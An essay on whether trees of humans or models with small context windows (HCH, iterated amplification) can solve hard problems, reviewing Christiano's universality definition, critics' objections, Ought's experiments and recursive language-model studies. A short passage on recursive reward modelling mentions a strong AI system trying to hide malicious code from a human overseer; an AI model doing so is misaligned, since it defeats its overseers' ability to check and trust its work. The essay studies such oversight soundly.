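Computer science offers a more principled reason to expect a threshold. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could calculate only certain kinds of mathematical table. The Analytical Engine he designed, which could choose its next steps based on its results, would have been able to run any program, given enough memory. Beyond that point, extra complexity makes a computer faster or more convenient but doesn't let it solve more problems in principle. If minds are similar, most people may already be past the threshold.

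The threshold Babbage crossed, however, was for running programs. People who can follow Rule 110 with a pencil and unlimited paper have crossed it too. Nobody has identified an equally sharp threshold for inventing the right program. There may be one, or inventing programs may depend on many separate abilities that people have to varying degrees.

### Attempts to define universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what the tree must achieve without specifying how it should reason. Roughly, the tree should know everything that any simpler computation knows. He called this property "ascription universality" because it depends on the beliefs an observer could reasonably ascribe to a computation. For example, someone might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes Black is winning.

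The tree has to do more than simulate such a program, because copies who worked through its calculations by hand would find the same move but might not know that Black was winning.

No fixed tree can know more than every possible program, so Christiano lets the tree grow with the complexity of the program it has to match. He also needs a judge, because even a well-informed forecaster will sometimes be less accurate than a lucky guesser. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E₁ for the tree's and E₂ for the program's. The tree *dominates* the program, from the judge's point of view, if

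E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. In other words, whatever the judge learns about the opinions of the tree and the program, the judge still trusts the tree. If the tree puts the chance of rain at 70% and the program puts it at 20%, a judge who knows both figures should settle on 70%. A judge who settled on 50% would be treating the program as a source of something the tree had missed.

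Christiano describes how a tree might meet this standard. Suppose a program predicts people's behaviour well because it relies on a rule such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If the copies can see the program's training data, they can work out how well the rule explains the data, come to trust the rule on that basis, and draw the same conclusions as the program. They would have learned something about Bob that none of them knew at the start.

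The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". A commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming something about how it makes mistakes. Christiano avoids choosing a single interpretation by requiring the tree to match the agent's beliefs under every reasonable one. But he has no precise account of which interpretations are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

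A more serious problem is that small windows can keep a tree of people from meeting Christiano's definition of universality. He doubts that a tree with unrestricted inputs would be universal, because arbitrarily complex messages would probably make people behave badly, so he wants a set of inputs small enough for people to handle sensibly but rich enough for universality. But his definition also requires the tree to know everything the judge knows. If the judge has seen a coin land heads and the tree has not, the judge is certain of heads while the tree assigns it 50%, and the equation fails. Likewise, a judge with ordinary human abilities has knowledge that people can use only on large inputs. A tree of impoverished overseers lacks that knowledge, so it fails the definition even if it reasons well.

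Christiano's way around this is to choose a judge who is also impoverished. He admits that this risks begging the question, since somebody still has to decide whether such a judge is good enough. A commenter thought it sensible to distrust, by default, a judge who knows less than you do. Christiano replied with the example of an AI that you would expect to behave well if you didn't know much chemistry. He said it might cause a chemical accident that you could have predicted, but that overall you should be fairly reassured. He agreed that nobody should have to rely on a guarantee of that form, and expected to replace the definition before anyone had to.

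## How much must each person know and hold in mind?

A common criticism of HCH is that, for it to work, each person would have to know far more, or learn far more in the time allowed, than any real person could. To discover general relativity, for example, someone in the tree might have to understand enough mathematics and physics to see how the two fit together. If so, adding more people who each understand a small part wouldn't help. Defenders of HCH answer that people can divide up that understanding or acquire some of it beforehand. Some also think that HCH doesn't have to do anything that ambitious.

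### Three million years, one day at a time

The number of people in cousin_it's tree, which has ten levels and ten questions per person, is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111.

With one day each, they work for three million years in total. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, said that his guess about getting from no calculus to general relativity depended on the person. cousin_it thought one day was too short even to become fluent in calculus and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for someone at each level, but nobody replied.

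The total of 1.1 billion days of work tells us little about what anyone in the tree could achieve. Nine out of ten copies are on the bottom level, where each works for a day and can't ask anyone for help. If every copy sends out all ten questions at once, no chain of reasoning contains more than ten days of thought. Chains can be longer if each copy waits for one answer before asking the next question, because later helpers can then build on what earlier ones found. In the extreme case, all 1.1 billion days follow one another. But still nobody thinks for more than a day, and each new copy has to learn about the earlier work from messages.

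How far they get depends on how quickly people can learn what others have discovered. Suppose a copy can learn in one day what took c days to work out, and has to master everything found so far before adding to it. If there are already K days' worth of discoveries, learning them takes K/c of a day, which leaves 1 − K/c for new work. After that copy has finished, the total is

K + 1 − K/c.

Each copy can add less as K rises, and K never exceeds c. If c is 30, the first 30 copies produce about 19 days' worth of discoveries. All the copies together would do three million years of labour and produce less than one person could in 30 days.

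Good textbooks can greatly raise c. Students learn in months what took mathematicians centuries to discover, so for established subjects c may be in the thousands. But the copies would have to write those textbooks themselves, and there would still be a limit. The limit disappears only if a copy can make progress without mastering everything that came before, and cousin_it's side and Christiano's disagree mainly about whether it can.

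The answer may also depend on whose copies make up the tree. Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's essay, described HCH as a family of systems that differ in which person they use and how long that person can think. He was unsure whether anyone exists whose copies, with an hour each, could together answer questions at a superhuman level.

### Why Yudkowsky's workers have only a day

In Yudkowsky's challenge about Hessian-free optimisation, each worker lives for only one day. He explains in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that the reason for this limit is practical. The system learns from examples of people at work, and, as he understood the plan, nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. A million examples would take about 2,700 years of labour at a day each, or 82,000 at a month each.

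He had also understood that the simulated people might be less capable than the average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many of them there were. But he thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things". So his objection is mostly about how much each copy can understand, and much less about using copies.

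Understanding also matters to Yudkowsky's argument that the workers' good intentions wouldn't keep the system safe. Christiano had described people passing around one another's phone numbers with no one having an overview, which Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like.

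Christiano replied that he planned to start with agents that weren't pursuing harmful goals, and to combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing any process that pursued such goals. He said he wasn't relying on the good intentions of the parts to make the whole safe.

A commenter compared the tree to a company, which can do things that no single employee could. The commenter suggested that companies mostly avoid extreme misbehaviour because executives have a rough picture of the whole and rely on managers for the details. A tree could also keep an outline at the top and details below. But executives usually spend years learning about their business, while a copy of Hugh has only a day to understand the outline.

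Hessian-free optimisation was too hard a test for the experiments Christiano wanted to run, because machine learning in 2018 was far from being able to invent new algorithms. But he thought he could demonstrate things that looked even harder to him.

In the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one commenter predicted that people with moderate training could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without just acting as parts of a computer, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Asked about them two years later, the commenter said that they hadn't appeared and that progress had been much slower than hoped. The commenter had mostly revised their views about people and institutions, but accepted that others might draw different conclusions. The lack of demonstrations is some evidence that the task is harder than its defenders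 expected, though it doesn't show that people can't divide it.

### Does a theory have to fit in one person's head?

Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that HCH could solve a problem such as how to upload a human mind to a computer, which might take a competent scientist at least a year. A defender of Christiano's approach asked whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each and one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter found this plausible, but was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. The trillion scientists would work for 19 million years in total, about ten thousand times as long as the 100,000.

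The commenter argued that someone with a week could spend a day or two learning a summary of everything found so far and then add to it. Someone with half an hour couldn't, so the knowledge would have to be spread across people who would in effect be running a program that none of them understood. The commenter drew a comparison with alchemists, who partly overcame the shortness of life by passing on condensed insights to their successors.

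The earlier calculation gives a similar result. If each scientist has to master everything found so far, the total cannot exceed c times the length of one scientist's working life. To produce a year's worth of discoveries, scientists who have a week each would need to learn more than 52 times as fast as they discover, and those who have ten minutes each would need to learn more than 52,000 times as fast.

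The defender replied that people can divide a theory as well as the work. If a theory is the only one that meets two conditions, one person could keep track of the first condition and another of the second. The defender thought people could divide anything they could state formally, including calculus.

The rule for differentiating a product shows how this might work. The derivative of [1] × [2] is the derivative of [1] times [2], plus [1] times the derivative of [2]. A copy of Hugh who receives x² × sin x can send x² to one copy and sin x to another. They look up the answers, 2x and cos x, and the first copy combines them into 2x sin x + x² cos x. None of the three has to be fluent in calculus. The defender thinks that fluency is mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal rules would also reach, and that a large tree can use the slower method.

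This is a good answer to cousin_it if the copies only need to use calculus. It doesn't explain how people who have never heard of calculus would discover its rules or realise that a problem about falling objects requires a derivative.

The defender suggested that copies could replace a flash of insight with a search through ideas that a person might propose. If Hugh has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of the right idea in a day, a billion copies should think of it about a thousand times. The copies would need different hints, since identical copies with the same question would all have the same idea. But the defender acknowledged that other copies would still have to judge the proposals safely, and may need to know the subject well to do that.

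Research may also be hard to divide because a result in one line of work changes how people should approach all the others. One commenter imagined a version of AlphaGo that improved its intuition during a game, using what it learned from one sequence of moves to judge the rest. In HCH, copies in different branches have no direct way to share such lessons. The commenter could imagine a scientist spending a week catching up on earlier work, then being replaced by another who had to do the same.

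The defender answered that a copy who needs a result from another branch can have the tree redo that branch's work. This takes more nodes but no direct link between the branches. But it doesn't make the result quicker to learn, so it helps only if the copy can use the result without mastering all the work behind it.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

How much someone needs to know in advance also depends on how much they can see. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes a high-bandwidth overseer, who receives an ordinary request, has between 15 minutes and a day to handle it, and can read as much of the material as time allows. The main requirement is that the overseer is trying to help.

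A low-bandwidth overseer can read only what fits in a tiny window and has to pass along anything else unread. Saunders calculates that the window sizes Christiano considered, about 10 to 38 words of English, would hold only 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey.

High-bandwidth overseers can work out much of what to do when the question arrives. Someone who reads a summary of the important facts might make a good decision without a theory of how to make decisions. Saunders is mainly unsure whether people can split tasks well enough. He asks, for example, whether a group could solve a math textbook problem if none of them understood the material and each had only 15 minutes with the book.

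Low-bandwidth overseers need other people to do much more of this thinking in advance. The designers have to know how to break tasks into tiny pieces and how to keep the system corrigible, which roughly means that it helps people notice and correct its mistakes. They currently have no precise definition of corrigibility. They also need a procedure for answering difficult philosophical questions, such as what makes one theory of rational decision better than another. The overseers can't supply these answers with common sense, because they never see enough of the question. A lookup table that replaced them would have to contain the results of all this preparation.

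Saunders warns against combining evidence about the two kinds of overseer. People with a whole day seem likely to manage, but Christiano's optimism shouldn't make anyone more confident of that, because Saunders thinks the version Christiano considered most likely to work uses low-bandwidth overseers. If people who can read freely fail at a task, low-bandwidth overseers will fail too. If people who can read freely succeed, somebody still has to find a way to divide each of their steps into much smaller ones that low-bandwidth overseers can do.

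In a later discussion, one researcher thought that low-bandwidth overseers were unlikely to be competitive with other AI systems, though it would be nice if they were. The researcher didn't explain this doubt in detail, but the loss of skills such as translation would be one reason, since a competitor could train a model on whole problems directly. The researcher preferred to filter out strange inputs. Another participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer.

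### Training people in advance

cousin_it's objection assumes that people have to learn calculus during their one day in the tree. They could learn it beforehand instead. If Hugh spent a year studying calculus before anyone copied him, every copy would begin the day already fluent.

The person being copied could also learn how to work with the other copies. Suppose a safety team writes a manual on splitting questions and combining answers, tests it on many people, and then hires Bob, who studies it carefully before answering anything and then follows it. Bob can do more than a lookup table could, just as a trained translator can handle any ten-word sentence although nobody could list them all in a table. HCH then becomes a shared policy that every copy has learned and expects the others to follow. Messages should also be shorter, because a copy can refer to a procedure in the manual without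 explaining it.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post understood Christiano's approach in much the same way. On this reading, the copies' good intentions ensure only that nobody tries to sabotage the system, and the system is safe because its designers thought carefully in advance about how the copies should act.

This reply gives up part of HCH's appeal. Supporters had hoped that a system built from human reasoning would cope with problems its designers hadn't anticipated. The more closely Bob follows the manual, the more its writers have to anticipate. He can still notice a typing error or realise that a question makes no sense, but a small window gives him fewer chances to do so.

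Training also can't provide knowledge that nobody has yet. A physicist in 1905 couldn't have taken a course in general relativity, because Einstein didn't complete the theory until 1915. If HCH is to go beyond what people already know, the manual has to teach people how to make discoveries together, and the copies still have to pass on what they find.

A trained model could bring far more background knowledge than any person. The researcher who doubted low-bandwidth overseers expected people to drop out of the process fairly early. Once a model had learned to divide questions well, its copies would consult one another. cousin_it's point about learning calculus in a day would matter much less for a model that already knew calculus, but the model would still have to learn any new theory from messages.

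### Settling for a team that matches an expert

Defenders of HCH often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time. When the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked why anyone should expect the two to be similar, Christiano said he had that similarity in mind if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. He added that it isn't clear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years.

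Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the comparison didn't have to be literally true. He thought it mostly served to make a weaker claim plausible. For safety, the argument needs something like the claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as one expert.

Shah applied this to a business owner who needs a contract but knows little law. Given a year to study, the owner might do as well as an owner who was already an expert. Shah hoped that a team of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) copies of the owner could also match the expert. This is much less ambitious than getting from no calculus to general relativity, because the copies can look up what lawyers have already written down. But during that year the owner would also learn which laws matter and what can go wrong, and a copy with little time may not know what to look for.

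Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in the discussion, gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. Suppose there are 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and 30 features to check, such as safety and price. Then 270,000 copies can each check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies combine these findings into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and others compare the 9,000 neighbourhoods in pairs, which takes 14 rounds. No copy needs much knowledge or a large context window. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems can be split up. The house problem can be split up because Hugh can list the features in advance and judge most of them separately.

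The weaker claim fits Saunders's account of Christiano's goal. According to Saunders, the approach is meant only to produce a system as capable as some known machine learning algorithm that isn't aligned with human values, and Christiano doesn't claim that it could directly solve every problem a person can. But as AI improves, the system has to match more capable algorithms. A team that matches a human lawyer may not be able to supervise a model that is better than any lawyer. In iterated amplification, each round uses copies of a better model, so the team improves too, and the claim has to hold again at every round.

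Some later plans don't rely on HCH. In 2023, OpenAI was exploring ways for people to supervise AI systems with help from other AI systems. One was recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike, then a leading safety researcher there, had helped develop. Christiano said that Leike's argument for its safety "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH" and relies instead on claims about contests between teams of weaker systems and stronger ones. For example, a strong system might try to hide malicious code from a person helped by a similarly capable system.

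The person and their assistants only have to detect what is wrong with the code, not write it. They may need little background knowledge if an assistant can point to one suspicious line and explain what it does. But if the harm comes from an interaction between many parts of a large program, they may need to understand almost as much as its author. Christiano also thought it unlikely that debate or amplification would keep working indefinitely without major new ideas. So these plans might be useful for some time even if cousin_it is right about HCH.

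### What each position requires

Each of these positions assumes something different about the window, time and background knowledge of a single person:

| Position | Window | Time | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess about general relativity | What someone can read in a day, with pointers to the rest | One day | No calculus, but able to divide up research well |
| cousin_it's objection | A larger one would not help | Longer than one day | At least fluency in calculus, if one day is all they have |
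| Yudkowsky's objection | Enough to understand what the whole system is doing | Preferably a long life | Enough to understand the methods the system uses |
| Scientists who each master earlier work | Room to study a condensed version of it | About a week; half an hour is too short | Ordinary scientific training |
| Low-bandwidth overseers | About ten words, with pointers to the rest | Enough to answer a very simple question | Methods that the designers worked out in advance |
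| People who follow a shared manual | An ordinary question and the replies to it | Short, after long training | The manual and any existing knowledge it relies on |
| Shah's weaker claim | Enough for one part of the expert's task | Less than it takes to become an expert | Less than an expert's, with a way to look up the rest |

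## What happened when people solved problems in small, separate pieces?

People who solved problems in small, separate pieces mostly ran out of time or made mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran several experiments in which each person worked on a small piece of a problem. The participants finished few of the problems they attempted, and they were only moderately good at judging arguments one step at a time. But many of them were new to the work, and most had no agreed method. In an earlier project, researchers designed the method carefully, and people who each worked for as little as twenty seconds did almost as well as experts.

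### Programming in ten-minute turns

About a hundred programmers used the Relay app to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code that earlier players had left, add to them and hand over to the next person. Players could read as much as they had time for, so the experiment limited time rather than context size.

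Ought counted 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work, and the players solved four of them. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving math problems by relay*, estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. At 55 minutes each, the middle of that range, one person could have solved all 40 in about 37 hours.

Only four of the forty puzzles were solved, but it's hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work. The average puzzle received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 received at most 40 minutes. Many people working alone would also have failed in that time, and some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any conditions. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a controlled comparison, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

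The individual puzzles are more informative. On one puzzle, 41 players took turns for a total of nearly seven hours without solving it. A single wrong line of code remained at the end, probably because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. Scientists who each have to master all earlier work would face the same limit. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

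### Reading tests in ninety seconds

Mosaic, another of Ought's apps, was much closer to HCH. Each participant saw one question, could split it into subquestions for other people, and could pass on pointers to text. Over seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations worked mainly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. All but the last session had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per piece of work.

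A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. Since each session lasted an hour, the groups solved only a few questions. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but the sessions ended before anyone could confirm this.

The time limit also made people frantic. The organisers came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, which restricts context without rushing anyone. Participants never settled on shared habits. They disagreed, for instance, about whether to use leftover time or return it. A similar choice about budgets made a big difference in the search for the largest of a million numbers.

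Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, had much more success with a program that stores people's decisions and reuses them. He used it to work through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any program. The program could then use his stored decisions to evaluate every other expression automatically. But Elkins was following a standard procedure he already knew, whereas the people using Mosaic had to work out how to divide each question as they went.

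### Checking answers instead of finding them

In March 2019, the organisers switched from having people divide up tasks to having them divide up the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that tasks of any interesting complexity had needed extremely large trees, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

The new experiments used a game about album reviews. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a review, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole text. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and the other trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who decided between the experts' replies in the same way. The experts could lie, but anything they quoted from the review had to be accurate.

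By October, according to Ought, more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but the experiments had not shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over two months without reaching an answer. Many of the strategies people developed suited only this game, although the organisers had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Ought's staff also found it difficult to think of better ones.

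The last of these experiments used a fixed format. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and wrote a short argument for the claim, supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Each judge then rated one step, seeing about 400 to 600 characters of material from a review that might run to 5,000. Judges couldn't open the rest of the review. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought compared this with judges who saw a single step of quotations, or nothing but the claim:

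| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the longer arguments helped somewhat. But the organisers chose how to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and three other settings they reported gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The difference between 65% and 69% is also too small to show that longer arguments worked better than single steps.

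The system rejected most true claims partly because every step had to pass. The longer arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps are independent and each step of a sound argument passes 81% of the time, the whole argument passes 0.81^4.2, or about 41%, of the time. Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually be reliable. With the same number of branches at each level, such an argument would have about 150 steps. Smaller steps might be easier to judge, but each would have to pass 99.4% of the time, rather than 81%, for the system to accept even 42% of true claims.

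The judges' mistakes also show what people can miss when they see only small parts of a text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that the activists were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no quotation of 200 characters did. In another analysis with a looser standard, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. The opposing expert could only quote the review, so they had no way to show that something was absent from it.

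Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread too thinly for a few short quotations to convey it. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert state objections in their own words and using larger arguments, but had not tested either change.

### Twenty seconds each

In *Cascade* (2013), Chilton, Little and colleagues divided up the work of sorting a collection into categories and subcategories, a task that seems to need an overview. Their collections included 100 colours and 100 pieces of travel advice. Online workers spent as little as 20 seconds each, and none of them saw the whole collection.

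The first design resembled Relay, with workers taking turns improving a shared list of categories. Once the list reached about 50 categories, workers could barely read it in the time they had, and many didn't know what to do next. The researchers then asked workers to compare categories directly, but they disagreed about whether "air travel" meant the same as "flying" or was broader.

The final design gave workers three simple jobs. Some suggested a category for each of eight items. Others saw one item and picked the best of up to five suggestions. Others saw one item and up to seven categories, and marked the categories that fitted. Five people did each job. A suggestion was kept if at least two of them picked it. An item went into a category only if at least four out of five people agreed in a final round of voting. A program then dropped categories with fewer than two items, merged those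 that shared more than 75% of their items, and placed narrower categories inside broader ones.

On three collections, the results were 80 to 90% as good as experts' and took about six times as much labour. This is good evidence that people who each see only a small part of a problem can produce something that seems to require an overview. However, the program that assembled the categories had access to every worker's answers, and Chilton and colleagues had worked out the method in advance.

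None of these experiments deliberately restricted background knowledge, but they differed in almost everything else:

| Experiment | Main limit on each person | Access to more material | Practice | Shared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Ten minutes | All earlier notes and code | Little for most players | None at first |
| Mosaic | Usually 90 seconds | Pointers | Up to seven sessions | Proposed, but not consistently followed |
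| Album reviews | 650 characters | Up to six questions to experts | Repeated games over months | Left to participants |
| Film reviews | About 400 to 600 characters | None | Many hours for some | Fixed format |
| Sorting into categories | A few items, about 20 seconds | None | None needed | Designed by researchers |

### Do companies already show that this fails?

In 2022, John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people could have predicted Ought's results. His post, which he called a rant and said was deliberately one-sided, compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that companies divide mental work badly, even though they have strong financial reasons to do it well and most of their staff are honestly trying to help. In his experience, a product designer who can also program does far better than a designer and a programmer working together.

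Wentworth heard from a Relay participant that players mostly repeated each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. The organisers reported more mixed results. On one puzzle, for example, the players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

An engineer in the same discussion explained why teams find it hard to divide a design. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and somebody who knows only about the laser won't think of it. Ten people can manage because they constantly explain things to each other, so they all come to understand much of the project. The engineer expected a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, to fail completely.

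**Copies share the same goals.** Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, pointed out that economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms by conflicting interests, which copies of Hugh wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other completely but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which risks of infection were acceptable. The arguments stopped only when they put a price on risk, which let each person see how much their choices cost the others.

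Ought's experiments support Wentworth here, because the people using Relay and Mosaic struggled even though they were all trying to solve the same problems. Shared goals would remove a source of waste in companies, but they wouldn't help anyone read a ten-page document in ten minutes.

**Labour in HCH is free.** Companies have to economise on people, as Wei Dai also noted, while HCH can add any number of coordinators. Wentworth answered that if more coordinators would solve the problem, companies would already spend much more of their budgets on them, though he conceded that managters might avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. Extra people clearly help when they can start without catching up. The category project used them to collect several votes on every decision, but in Relay each extra player tended to leave the next one more to read. Any system that people actually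 build will also have to pay for its nodes.

**Real trees are too small.** Rohin Shah calculated that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per agent would approximate a team of 2^100 agents, which could use strategies that no company can. Wentworth objected that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend any failed idea by saying it might work at an enormous scale. He also worried that in a huge tree the most persuasive messages would spread furthest, true or not, even if every copy meant well.

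The size of the tree probably explains why so many Mosaic questions went unfinished, but not why the judges got many steps wrong in the film reviews, where the arguments they rated were complete and about four steps long.

**The participants had no good method.** Shah argued that designing a detailed procedure takes the same effort however many copies will follow it, whereas a company has to train every employee separately. Wentworth accepted this and thought testing it on people should be a high priority. Shah suspected the Relay players would have done much better if they had agreed on a procedure beforehand. Before anyone played, he predicted that one hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, and that on an easier one the fifth player might ignore the notes and solve it. Both a defender and a critic of the approach expected Relay to go badly, so its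 failure is little reason to prefer either view.

This seems to me the most convincing reply, because workers sorting travel advice failed with one method and succeeded with another. But the method has to be good as well as shared, because the film-review judges all followed the same format and did only moderately well. Ought recalled in its *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, that when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method was at fault or the task needed to be simpler. Chilton and colleagues tried several designs that failed before they found a method for one kind of task. HCH would need methods for every kind of question it receives, and either its designers or the copies would have to find them.

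## What happened when language models worked through small windows?

Language models have carried out very long computations through small windows when researchers gave them a good way to divide the work. Models that had to work out the division themselves usually did much worse, although training on examples helped.

These experiments test the same general claim as Ought's, but a model differs from a person in HCH in more than its background knowledge. Researchers can limit its window to an exact number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. They can also train it to divide questions in a particular way. A model also picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. Asking again can therefore reveal a mistake that identical copies of Hugh would all repeat.

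### Learning a search one step at a time

Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorems about recursion with small contexts, also trained a model with three billion parameters to use recursion on SAT puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. The researchers trained the model to imitate the recorded steps of a standard algorithm, which sets one variable to true, sees whether this leads to a contradiction, and goes back to try false if it does. Each copy of the model saw the original puzzle and the values chosen so far. It either answered yes or no, or picked one more value and called another copy.

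The model, which had trained only on easy and medium puzzles, was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model working in one context, scored 88%, 65% and 51%, but it had no special training on these puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from recursion. The hard set had only 100 puzzles, and 64% is a modest improvement on chance.

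The second experiment was a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained the same tiny model in three different ways to work out who wins from positions in Go on a 4×4 board. All three versions learned from the same exact solver, and had to reproduce its entire search:

| How the model worked | Most tokens visible at once | Searches of familiar length reproduced | Longer searches reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
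| One context, nothing erased | 16,356 | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| One context, with finished work erased | 595 | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursion | 54 | 91.8% | 38.5% |

On searches of familiar length, all three versions named the right winner at least 96% of the time. The smaller window therefore mainly helped the model follow the search correctly, especially when the search was long. In both experiments the researchers taught the model how to divide the problem, so neither tests whether it would have found the method itself.

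*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can do better when it sees less because there are fewer shortcuts for it to learn. Suppose a model is learning to work out expressions such as "double 2, square the result, then add 1", and in every training example the result of the first operation equals the final answer. A model that sees all the working can learn to give that first result as its answer, but a recursive model can't, because the copy doing the last operation sees only the result of the operation before it. With enough data, the model with one context does as well as the recursive one on problems like those in training, where the shortcut works, but the shortcut fails on longer problems. This advantage of recursion concerns how models learn from examples, so it wouldn't help Hugh, who already has his abilities.

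### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that had attempted the whole puzzle in one context became unreliable beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

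Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, a fresh copy of OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini. Each agent received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent.

A very low error rate would still have ruined the run. If a model makes one mistake per thousand steps, roughly the rate the researchers measured for replies of normal length, its chance of getting every move right is about 1 in 10^456. They therefore asked for several answers at every step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

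1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The actual run made no errors.

Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies in the wrong format and replies longer than 750 tokens, because very long replies were wrong about a tenth of the time. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

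The run also depended on each agent passing on everything the next one needed. Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so 32 bits are enough to record the position. The last agent needed no other information about the million moves before its own. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same design, under the name "atomic decomposition", on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about jumping checkers. An agent that sees no history can't get confused by it, but it also can't notice when the position it receives is legal but wrong.

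Like the people who could only apply Rule 110, these agents followed instructions that someone else had written. The run is therefore strong evidence that small windows allow long, reliable computations, but no evidence that the agents could have devised the strategy themselves.

### Does splitting the work lose information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that dividing a task among agents can only lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

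I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. Anyone who has C could write the team's messages themselves and then answer as the team would have done. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the team.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that the single agent can read all of C and use it perfectly. No node in HCH can do that when the material is larger than its window. The inequality therefore means only that an HCH tree can't beat an ideal reader with an unlimited window, which HCH's defenders can accept.

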